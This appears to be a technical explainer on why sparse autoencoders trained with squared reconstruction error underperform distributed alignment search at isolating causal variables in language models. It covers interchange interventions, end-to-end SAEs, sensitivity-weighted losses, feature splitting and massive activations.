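# Does the reconstruction loss explain why sparse autoencoders miss causal variables in language models?

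## What is being compared, and what does the claim say?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models hoping that each direction will match one recognisable concept. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the internal state accurately from few directions, without a list of concepts to match.

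Some researchers want to use those pieces to change one chosen fact inside the model, such as the country in which it places a city, and leave every other fact alone. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, that SAEs do worse on tests of this kind than distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method. One proposed explanation is that the squared-error training objective favours whatever varies often and widely in the model's internal state, including the identity of the city, over the attribute that the researcher wants to change.

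### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The model's layers, in sequence, revise these vectors. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer adds to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The residual stream has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama2-7B, where it passes through 32 layers.

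*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark on editing the attributes of cities, people and other entities. It intervenes on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, because everything a layer contributes has to go through that stream.

Researchers often call a single coordinate of the vector a neuron. A neuron usually helps represent several concepts, so it is unlikely that any one coordinate represents only a city's country. The country may still have its own subspace, the set of all vectors that can be made by combining a few directions, which isn't aligned with the coordinates. SAEs and DAS are two ways to look for such directions.

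### The sparse autoencoder

Write $x$ for an activation vector. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer list $h$, and the decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that latent's direction. Together, the columns form the dictionary, which usually has far more directions than $x$ has coordinates. Huang and colleagues used 16,384 latents for vectors of 4,096 numbers. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) started with 46,080 latents for vectors of 768 numbers.

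The standard training loss, averaged over a large sample of activation vectors, has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The other term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. Implementations hold the decoder's columns at a fixed length, since training could otherwise lower the penalty without making fewer latents active, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to match.

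L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, recommends comparing dictionaries at L0 values between 20 and 200. A top-k SAE sets L0 directly by keeping the k largest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. In either design, the loss has no term for countries or for the language model's output.

The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is never exact. The remainder, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the error term, and it matters when someone edits the latents. A researcher who changes $h$ to $h'$ can put the decoded result back into the model in two ways.

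- Leave the error term out. The model receives $W_D h' + b_D$, so it feels the edit and the reconstruction damage together.
- Add the error term back. The model receives $x + W_D(h' - h)$, so an edit that changes no latent changes nothing at all. But whatever part of the country sits in $e$ keeps its old value, whichever latents the researcher swaps.

Mueller and colleagues add the reconstruction error back. Karvonen and colleagues do so in some of their tests, but not in the attribute-editing test.

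### Swapping the country of Paris

A causal variable is a quantity in a proposed account of how the model computes its answer. For prompts about a city, Mueller and colleagues propose that the model stores separate values for the city's country, continent and language, selects the one the prompt calls for, and outputs it. If this account is right, changing the stored country should change only the answers about the country.

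An interchange intervention makes that change by copying in a value from a second input. For example, the base prompt could be "Paris is in the country of" and the source prompt could be "Tokyo is a large city".

1. Run the model on the source prompt and record the activation vector $x_s$ at the last token of "Tokyo", at a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base prompt as far as the same layer, which gives a vector $x_b$ at the last token of "Paris".
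3. Replace the part of $x_b$ that supposedly carries the country with the same part of $x_s$.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the output.

The answer should now be Japan. If the base prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as French. Swapping the entire vector would also change the first answer to Japan, but it would change the second to Japanese, because it would carry over everything about Tokyo. Huang and colleagues point out that taking values from a real input has an advantage over inventing them, because the model produces the real ones in ordinary use.

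Three scores turn this into a measurement.

- The cause score is the share of interventions, on prompts that ask for the targeted attribute, after which the model gives the source's value (Japan).
- The isolation score is the share of interventions, on prompts that ask for some other attribute, after which the model still gives the base's value (French). Where there are several other attributes, it is the average over them.
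- The disentanglement score is the average of the two, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$.

A method can get a disentanglement score of 0.5 without separating any attributes. If the two cities differ in every attribute, an intervention that does nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, which averages to 0.5. In the same case, a swap of the whole vector that works perfectly scores 1 on cause and 0 on isolation, so its average is also 0.5.

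Huang and colleagues warn that a perfect score of 1 may be impossible for any method, because the model itself may not represent two attributes separately. Some combinations are also odd. For example, changing the country but not the continent means placing Paris in both Japan and Europe. Gaps in the model's knowledge explain little of any failure, since these tests concentrate on cities and prompts that the model answers correctly without intervention.

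### Distributed alignment search

The explanation so far assumes we know which part of the vector to swap. DAS finds that part by training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, and one of their toy networks shows why the choice of directions matters.

The network computes "p and q". Its two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. Let the base input be p = 0, q = 1 and the source input be p = 1, q = 1. Swapping in the source's p should make the answer true. Swapping the first hidden unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still false. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and reapplying the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer is true. The network does represent p,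 but across both units rather than in either one alone.

In a language model nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it. The common version learns only the $k$ directions it needs. They have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and they form the rows of a matrix $W$. The intervention replaces $x_b$ with

$$x' = x_b + W^\top W (x_s - x_b)$$

The intervention subtracts Paris's vector from Tokyo's, projects the difference onto the learned subspace, and adds the result to Paris's vector. The part of Paris's vector orthogonal to the subspace doesn't change.

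Training compares the output after the swap with a label, the answer that the causal account predicts (here, Japan):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\text{output after the swap},\ \text{source's value}\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the label a low probability. The language model's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the directions. This loss alone does not penalize changes to the language attribute, so Huang and colleagues added a matching term for each of the other attributes, with the base's value as the label. They call the result multi-task DAS.

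The researcher normally sets $k$ by hand. Huang and colleagues tried values from 32 to 2,048. A variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns the size of the subspace, using a soft boundary that sharpens during training.

Because DAS has so much freedom to search, it may exploit structure that the network never learned. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. It found nothing to exploit in small networks, but it could partly steer the output through random structure when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. A high DAS score is therefore better evidence when it holds up on cities and prompts that DAS was not trained on.

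### The learned mask

An SAE comes with thousands of latents and no indication of which ones carry the country. Somebody has to choose. Most of the comparisons use a learned mask, which gives each latent a trainable number $m_i$ and mixes the base's activations with the source's:

$$h' = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \odot h_b + \sigma(m/T) \odot h_s$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder turns $h'$ back into an activation vector. The temperature $T$ falls during training, which pushes each mixing weight towards 0 (keep Paris's value) or 1 (take Tokyo's). The loss is the same cross-entropy on counterfactual labels as in DAS, sometimes with a penalty on mask size and sometimes with the extra terms for the other attributes.

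The procedure works on any set of units. Applying it to the raw coordinates of $x$, without a dictionary, gives the neuron baseline. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats swaps of raw coordinates as the special case of DAS in which the transformation is the identity. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, trained the same kind of mask on neurons and on the latents of four SAEs, so only the units differed.

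Huang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the SAE latents and kept the latents with large weights. A latent can predict the country well and still have little effect on the answer, so their SAE scores partly measure how well this selection works. They are not directly comparable with scores obtained using a mask.

### Where the labels come in

DAS and the mask can use the same loss, prompts and labels, but DAS uses the labels to learn its directions, while the mask uses them only to switch existing SAE directions on or off. Those directions are already fixed by the SAE's training on general text, which doesn't use the labels.

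DAS has much more freedom than a mask. With 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, DAS adjusts 524,288 numbers, though the directions must stay at right angles to each other. A mask over 16,384 latents adjusts 16,384 numbers, each of which ends up either including or excluding a latent.

Chaudhary and Geiger point out that an SAE could do as well as DAS if its latents spanned the subspaces that DAS finds. The form of an SAE allows such latents, so DAS is not guaranteed to win, and the comparison is informative about SAEs. If the latents are missing, training failed to produce them, and the dispute is over which part of the training is responsible.

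The neuron baseline is useful because neither a reconstruction loss nor labels shaped its raw coordinates. An SAE's loss therefore cannot explain any gap between neurons and DAS. Comparing SAE latents with neurons comes closer to isolating what the dictionary adds or removes.

### Three versions of the claim

"The reconstruction loss is to blame" can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

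**Squared error is at fault.** Braun and colleagues state this version most plainly, saying that SAEs have the "wrong goal". How much a direction contributes to squared error may have little to do with how much it affects the model's output. If an SAE fails to reconstruct a large movement that later layers ignore, its loss rises as much as it would for an equally large movement that determines the answer. Braun and colleagues add that if activations consisted of a small, finite set of true features, an SAE would find them all, and minimising squared error would do no harm. The problem arises when there is more to represent than the dictionary has room for.

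Their remedy is the end-to-end SAE. It drops the reconstruction loss, feeds the rebuilt vector through the rest of the frozen model, and penalises any change in the output distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert h \rVert_1$$

KL measures how far the new output distribution $\hat{y}$ is from the original $y$, and $\phi$ has the same role as $\lambda$. The sparsity penalty remains, and training still uses no task labels. A second variant adds squared reconstruction error at all later layers to keep the model's computation close to the original. This restores part of the reconstruction objective that the change was meant to remove, so the first variant is the cleaner test.

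**Any objective that ignores the task is at fault.** On this view, squared error is just one example. The general argument comes from work on disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a set of data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that no unsupervised method can do this for arbitrary data without built-in assumptions. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that for any set of factors there is another, entangled with it, that produces exactly the same data. For example, two independent quantities with bell-curve distributions of equal width form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud doesn't change how it looks, so no amount of data reveals the original axes.

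Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that minimising an SAE's loss yields a sparse set of directions but does not establish that the set is unique. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two features always occur together and no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

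The theorem does not prove that SAEs must fail, because sparsity is itself a built-in assumption. If usually only one of the two quantities is active at a time, the points lie along the axes instead of in a round cloud, and a rotation is detectable. Experiments are needed to test whether sparsity picks out a city's country in a real model.

**The sparsity constraint is the cause.** Karvonen and colleagues describe one way this can happen, called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for India and a latent for Asia. Both are active on an Indian city, which is redundant because India implies Asia. If the India latent's direction already includes the Asian part, the Asia latent can stay inactive on Indian cities, and the reconstruction is equally good with one fewer active latent. But swapping the Asia latent will then fail to change which continent the model assigns to an Indian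 city.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a cleaner case. Its activation vectors have one stable component, of size $a$ along a direction $v_1$, and a second component that spreads random variation evenly over $k-1$ further directions. The dictionary contains exactly these $k$ directions, all at right angles. If the SAE keeps only the $K$ largest coefficients and $a$ is large, it keeps $v_1$ and $K-1$ of the others. When $k$ is much larger than $K$, most of the spread-out variation is lost, even though the dictionary is perfect. An attribute that the model stores across many weak directions would be mostly lost in the same way.

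Each version predicts something different about the gap between SAEs and DAS when researchers alter the training.

| Change to SAE training | If squared error is at fault | If ignoring the task is at fault | If sparsity is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the model's output instead of its activations; keep the sparsity penalty; no labels | Gap narrows | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Keep squared error; loosen or redesign the sparsity rule; no labels | Gap stays | Gap stays, unless the new rule happens to suit the task | Gap narrows |
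| Keep squared error and sparsity; add a loss on counterfactual labels | Gap narrows only if the new term outweighs squared error | Gap narrows | Gap narrows little while few latents may be active |

The predictions are less independent than the columns suggest. With no limit on active latents, any full set of directions at right angles reconstructs every vector exactly, so squared error hardly favours one set over another. The sparsity rule means that something has to be dropped, and squared error then determines what. In the example with the perfect dictionary, keeping the $K$ largest coefficients also minimises squared error. The case against the reconstruction loss therefore depends on what is kept when squared error is minimised under the sparsity rule.

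## What does squared reconstruction error reward?

For a single direction, a few lines of algebra give the answer. Let $d$ be a direction of length one, at right angles to everything else that the activation vectors contain. On a fraction $p$ of tokens the direction is active, which means that the vector includes $c\,d$ for some positive coefficient $c$. On the other tokens the coefficient is zero. If the dictionary has no latent for $d$, every token on which the direction is active adds $c^2$ to the squared error. Averaged over all tokens, the omission costs

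$$p \cdot \mathbb{E}[c^2 \mid \text{active}]$$

The decoder's bias $b_D$ recovers part of this. The decoder adds the same bias to every reconstruction, so the bias can supply the direction's average coefficient, which is $p\mu$ if $\mu$ is the mean coefficient on active tokens. The remaining cost is

$$p \cdot \mathbb{E}[c^2 \mid \text{active}] - p^2\mu^2$$

This is the variance of the coefficient over all tokens. For a rare direction, $p^2$ is tiny, so the bias hardly reduces the error. A direction with the same coefficient on every token has no variance, so it needs no latent, however large the coefficient is. A latent reduces the error by the amount of variation it captures, regardless of its effect on the model's output.

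The sparsity penalty increases the relative advantage of large coefficients. Under the standard loss, the best activation for a coefficient $c$ is $c - \lambda/2$, and the latent stays off if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. Ignoring the bias, the latent lowers the loss by $(c - \lambda/2)^2$ on each token where it is active. With $\lambda = 2$, a coefficient of 10 lowers the loss by 81, compared with 100 without the penalty, while a coefficient of 2 lowers it by 1, compared with 4.

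*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats SAE training as dividing a fixed number of latents among many features. In its simplest case, every feature has size one. When feature $i$ is active, missing it adds 1 to the loss and reconstructing it adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so a latent for it reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. The best dictionary with $N$ latents therefore covers only the $N$ most common features. Frequency determines which features are covered only because all the sizes are equal here. In general, size matters more, since doubling a feature's frequency $p$ doubles the reduction in loss from its latent, while doubling its size $c$ quadruples it.

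Frequency also matters less once a direction has a latent. The width of the dictionary limits how many directions get one, and which ones do depends on the average error over all tokens. The limit on active latents applies to each token separately, so whether a latent is active depends on the size of its coefficient on that token, however rare the direction is elsewhere.

### The comparison with principal component analysis

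Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way of summarising vectors with a few directions. It subtracts the mean and finds the $k$ directions, all at right angles, that leave the smallest squared error. These are the $k$ directions of greatest variance, and the error is the sum of the variances along the remaining directions.

Omitting a direction adds the same squared error in PCA as in an SAE, but an SAE doesn't rank directions by variance alone. Suppose one direction is active on 1% of tokens at size 10, and another varies on every token with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances are 0.99 and 1, so PCA ranks them about equally. In an SAE, the rare direction needs an active latent on only 1% of tokens and reduces squared error by 100 on each, while the other needs one on nearly every token and reduces squared error by about 1 on average. An SAE can therefore keep a rare direction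 that PCA would drop.

PCA also cannot return more directions than the vector has coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives this as a reason for using SAEs, because a model may represent more features than it has coordinates. Neither method uses information about what later layers do with a direction.

### Measuring an error by its effect on the output

The alternative is to price an error by how far it moves the model's predictions. Write $P_x$ for the distribution over the next token when the activation vector is $x$, and suppose the SAE replaces $x$ with $x - e$. The KL divergence between the two distributions is zero when $e$ is zero and can never be negative. It is therefore at a minimum there, its first-order term vanishes, and the leading term is quadratic:

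$$\mathrm{KL}(P_x \,\|\, P_{x-e}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e, \qquad F = J^\top S J$$

The matrix $J$ shows how much each candidate token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) changes with a small step along each coordinate of $x$. The matrix $S = \mathrm{diag}(P_x) - P_x P_x^\top$ converts changes in logits into changes in the token probabilities. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

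The quantity $e^\top F e$ is the variance of the logit changes across candidate tokens, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. It is zero for an error that raises every logit by the same amount. Suppose instead that only two answers are possible and the error shifts one logit by 1. Then $\tfrac{1}{2} e^\top F e$ is about 0.125 if the model gives each answer a probability of one half, and about 0.005 if it gives one of them 99%. By this measure, the same error has about 25 times as much effect when the model is undecided.

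Squared error agrees with this measure only if $F$ is the same multiple of the identity matrix on every token. Otherwise, errors in some directions or on some tokens matter more than others. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) call this discrepancy an "objective-metric mismatch" in *The Geometric Wall*. They note that $J$ may send some directions to zero, in which case a small movement along them has no first-order effect on the output. They raise this as a theoretical point and do not measure it.

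Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, split the expected cost into two factors:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[e^\top F e] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{\lambda}$ (unrelated to the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$) is the average sensitivity along the directions of the errors. SAE training targets only the second factor, the squared error. A dictionary with a smaller squared error than another can therefore do more damage to the output if its errors lie along more sensitive directions.

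This analysis assumes that reconstruction errors are small. Bernas and colleagues show that what the formula leaves out is at most a term that grows with the cube of the error's length, so the approximation may be poor when a dictionary completely misses a large direction. The end-to-end SAE avoids the approximation by running the rest of the model and measuring the KL divergence directly.

### An example in which the order reverses

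Consider two invented directions. Sensitivity here means $d^\top F d$, in arbitrary units, because only the ratio affects the order.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which it is active | 10% | 0.1% |
| Size when active | 10 | 5 |
| Squared error if omitted | 10 | 0.025 |
| Sensitivity of the output | 0.01 | 10 |
| Squared error × sensitivity | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The bias would reduce the first 10 to 9, and the factor of one half in the formula would halve both entries in the last row, but neither changes the order. If the dictionary has room for one more latent, adding A would reduce squared error 400 times as much as adding B, even though B's effect on the output is 2.5 times as large as A's.

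The ranking reverses because B is 1,000 times as sensitive as A, which outweighs the variance ratio of 400. If B were only 100 times as sensitive, squared error would have chosen correctly. Unequal sensitivity reverses the ranking only when the variable with the lower variance is the more sensitive one, and the sensitivity ratio is larger than the variance ratio.

Directions also compete for active latents. Suppose A and B both have latents and are both present on a token, but the SAE can activate only one more latent. Activating A's latent would reduce squared error by 100, and activating B's would reduce it by 25, so minimizing the loss selects A. That is the wrong choice if the sensitivity ratio is above 4. This threshold is lower than before because B's rarity no longer counts against B.

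### Reconstruction weighted by importance

If $F$ were known and constant, a standard SAE could be made to weight errors correctly by training it on activations multiplied by $F^{1/2}$, because ordinary squared error on those vectors equals $e^\top F e$. In practice, $F$ changes from token to token and takes a lot of compute to calculate. Wang and colleagues report that building $J$ for a model with eight billion parameters would take thousands of passes at every step.

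Estimating $F$ from gradients takes less compute. If we sample next tokens from the model's own predictions and compute the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to $x$, the average outer product of each gradient with itself is exactly $F$. Using the actual next tokens gives a similar matrix, though Bernas and colleagues caution that the two may differ.

Chowdhury, Asante and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, use squared gradients to compress language models. Their method weights the error in each coordinate by

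$$a_i^2 = (1-\eta)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]}{\text{mean over coordinates}} + \eta$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to coordinate $i$, and $\eta$ sets how much of the ordinary squared error to retain. They prove that the best directions are then the leading eigenvectors of the matrix with entries $a_i a_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j)$. With $\eta = 1$ every weight is 1 and the method reduces to PCA. For a case where the weights matter, take two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1 and squared weights 0.2 and 1.8. PCA keeps the first coordinate. The weighted variances are 0.8 and 1.8, so *IMPACT* keeps the second.

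This is a coarse version of $F$. It has one weight per coordinate, averaged over the data, so it can miss a sensitive direction that runs across many coordinates. The method also finds fewer directions than there are coordinates, whereas an SAE finds more.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, observes that ordinary dictionary learning "ignores gradients and weights". It suggests keeping squared error in the SAE loss and adding two terms. One penalises $|e \cdot \nabla_x L|$, a first-order estimate of how much the reconstruction error $e$ changes the language model's loss $L$. The other encourages only a few latents to have a large estimated effect on $L$.

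### The case that capacity goes to waste

Braun and colleagues object to squared error partly because the number of latents is fixed, so much of the dictionary may go to directions like A while directions like B get nothing. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Features that Make a Difference* and add that a language model may represent orders of magnitude more features than the largest dictionaries hold.

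This competition disappears in the case they concede, where activations combine a small, finite set of true features. A wide enough dictionary has a latent for every feature, so it doesn't matter that squared error would have ranked A above B.

Two theoretical papers show what the concession requires. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that a finite list of features, longer than the list of coordinates, produces the activations. They prove that the true features minimise squared error under three conditions:

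- the dictionary has at least as many latents as there are features;
- no two features point in directions less than 90 degrees apart;
- the features are so sparse that almost never more than one is active at a time.

This solution is also unique if there are as many latents as features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features to be present at once. They prove that, under their own assumptions, a training algorithm which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it is active recovers all the features. The guarantee does not extend to SAE training in general.

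Cui and colleagues find that recovery generally fails without extreme sparsity. In one of their examples, two features lie in exactly opposite directions and have sizes 1.0 and 0.8 on the same input. They nearly cancel, and the SAE recovers 0.2 of the first and none of the second. Squared error isn't the cause, because the model's later layers receive the same 0.2 and a loss based on the output would have no more information. Cui and colleagues propose a weighted reconstruction loss as a remedy, but its weights depend on how many features share a coordinate, not on the output.

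Braun and colleagues answer their own concession by pointing to feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues observed in 2023 that larger, sparser dictionaries divide one feature into several more specific ones. In the limit, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every data point. Dictionaries would then have no natural size at which they are complete, and every real one would have to leave something out.

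The formula for a latent's worth shows how a split can displace a rare feature. Suppose a common word appears on 2% of tokens and already has a latent. In a quarter of its uses, the context shifts the activation vector by a distance of 3. A specialised latent pointing to the shifted position reduces the average squared error by $0.005 \times 9 = 0.045$. It replaces the general latent on those tokens, so it doesn't increase the number of active latents. A latent for direction B reduces the error by only 0.025, so the loss favours the split, even if later layers ignore the distinction.

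Michaud and colleagues model how an SAE could use many latents on one common feature instead of learning rare ones. Some features may be continuous, such as a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents that each cover a smaller part of the circle. Suppose that the loss on such a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents cover it, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding latents to the common feature eventually lowers the loss more than learning rare features does. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

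It is unknown whether real dictionaries behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, their toy SAEs soon stopped adding useful latents. They do not know which case is closer to a language model.

This leaves the waste argument plausible but unproven. Feature splitting shows that dictionaries can always describe more variation, but not that the extra variation is unimportant to the model. Braun and colleagues say only that an SAE "may" waste capacity. As a possible symptom of waste, they cite work that traced a significant share of some causal effects to the SAE's error term. They also found one high-variance direction in GPT-2 small that hardly affected the output, yet a standard SAE reconstructed it faithfully.

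### When the mismatch matters

Either latents or places among the active ones have to be scarce, and extra width alone may not end the shortage. Zaher and colleagues start from a law that earlier researchers fitted at one layer of a GPT-4-series model, in which the reconstruction loss with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, is

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The exponent $\alpha(k)$ is separate from the $\alpha$ of Michaud and colleagues. A wider dictionary shrinks the first term, but the second is a floor that depends only on how many latents may be active, so a shortage can persist at any width.

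Sensitivity also has to differ between directions, and the evidence for this is mixed. Olmo and colleagues report that the effect of an error on the model's loss can vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on its direction, though the typical variation is smaller. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by its sensitivity. When Salfati added noise of a fixed size along each of GPT-2's 768 principal directions, the average effect on predictions was roughly the same for all.

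Salfati concludes that importance is spread broadly over the directions. But under the paper's formula, importance would be proportional to variance if sensitivity were equal across directions, and variance is highly concentrated in GPT-2. Squared error would then weight the directions roughly by their importance.

The two findings are compatible, because Salfati's figure is an average over tokens. What a latent is worth to the output depends on sensitivity at the tokens where its direction is active:

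$$p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[c^2\, d^\top F(x)\, d \mid \text{active}\big]$$

A direction can be unremarkable on average and still matter a lot on the few tokens where it is active. Principal directions are also likely to blend many features, which would make the model's sensitivity to them more uniform.

### Sensitivity to everything, and relevance to one variable

Even a perfect estimate of $F$ would not single out the country of a city, because $F$ measures how much a movement changes the prediction in any respect. Wang and colleagues use a separate vector $q$ to measure how much the movement changes one chosen contrast, which in their experiments is a grammatical one such as "run" against "runs". For the running example, $q$ could be the gradient of the logit for "Japan" minus the logit for "France". The error's effect on that contrast is measured by $(q^\top e)^2$, which can be zero even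 when the error lies along a direction that is highly sensitive under $F$.

Averaging over ordinary text adds a second difficulty. Most sentences that mention Paris don't depend on which country it is in. Suppose direction B carries the country, and the output's sensitivity to it is 10 on one in a thousand of the tokens where it is active and zero on the rest. Its average sensitivity falls from 10 to 0.01, and its weighted worth from 0.25 to 0.00025. Direction A, at 0.1, is again worth 400 times as much.

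The loss for an end-to-end SAE trained on general text is also an average over that text, so a direction's weight in the loss depends on how much the model uses it there. DAS trains on prompts chosen for the attributes under test, so a direction that matters only when a prompt asks for the country matters in a large share of the training examples.

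## Do trained dictionaries spend capacity on variation that hardly affects behaviour?

To show that a dictionary wastes capacity, researchers have to measure both how much a component contributes to squared error and how far the model's output moves when they change that component. Few experiments have made both measurements on a trained SAE.

### Keeping only the high-variance directions

Testing whether variance predicts effect doesn't require an SAE. Salfati projected GPT-2's activations in layers 3 to 8 onto their top principal directions, discarded the rest, and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 47 tokens.

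| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

The last 0.1% of the variance lies in 512 directions, and discarding them triples the perplexity, so together these low-variance directions matter a great deal. But the experiment doesn't show that the high-variance directions are unimportant. Testing that would require removing the top 8 directions and keeping the other 760. The projection is also much more restrictive than an SAE, which can use different directions for each token.

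Salfati applied canonical correlation analysis to Mistral 7B. This method finds the directions in one set of vectors that correlate most strongly with directions in another. The 128 directions in block 15 that best predicted the final block's output had only 4% overlap with the 128 directions of greatest variance.

That figure is close to chance if overlap means the average squared projection of one set onto the other, since two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%. So variance and predictiveness appear to be unrelated here, not opposed. This is partly a result of the method, because CCA rescales all directions to equal variance before comparing them. CCA also measures correlation rather than effect, and a direction can predict the final block without influencing it if both depend on the same earlier word.

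### One component with almost all the variance

Salfati also found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after block 3. The likely reason is massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Variance depends on squared values, so a few such tokens can outweigh all the others. Massive activations draw the model's attention to those tokens, and their values can be nearly the same regardless of the text.

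Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the activation variance lies along a single direction in the middle layers of ten language models. The share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced that share from 97% to 3%.

They then trained top-k SAEs with 64 active latents per token. The fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained splits into two parts:

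$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $w$ is the dominant component's share of the variance, $U_1$ is the unexplained fraction along that component, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained fraction everywhere else. The SAEs reconstructed the dominant component almost exactly, so $U_{\text{total}}$ was close to $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. In Qwen-2.5-7B they explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant component. The usual score understated the error outside that component by a factor of about 890.

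So far this is only a fault in the measurement, since the score would miss the error whether or not the SAE wasted any latents. To see how much capacity the dominant component used, Delisle and Tan looked at which latents represented it. In each dictionary, between 38 and 106 latents were at least partly aligned with the component, about 1% of the latents in use. On tokens with massive activations, these latents filled about 63 of the 64 active slots in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

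A single latent aligned with the component could reconstruct it, but several partly aligned latents can do so equally well if their other parts cancel out. A top-k SAE has no penalty for using more of the 64 active latents it is allowed. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the size of the activations, which raises the loss for partly aligned latents. In GPT-2, separately trained SAEs then shared 95% of their 50 most important latents, up from 6%, while reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%. The choice of latents here therefore depends on the sparsity rule rather than on squared error.

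The shared representation also distorts rankings of latents by importance. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. Deleting one of the partly aligned latents breaks the cancellation among the others. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant component, the loss rose, on average, 88% to 100% as much as when they removed the whole latent.

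### Training without the dominant component

Their fix, which they call bypass, has three steps.

1. Find the dominant direction and subtract each activation vector's component along it.
2. Train the SAE on what remains.
3. Add the exact component back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

| Measurement | Effect of bypass |
|---|---|
| Share of the 50 most important latents that recur in another training run, in the affected models | up from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% |
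| Unexplained variance outside the component | 33.9% lower in Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.8–4.9% lower in the other models |
| Damage to the model's predictions from using the reconstruction | up to 44% lower |
| Accuracy of classifiers that use 20 latents, averaged over four tasks | changes by less than 1 percentage point |
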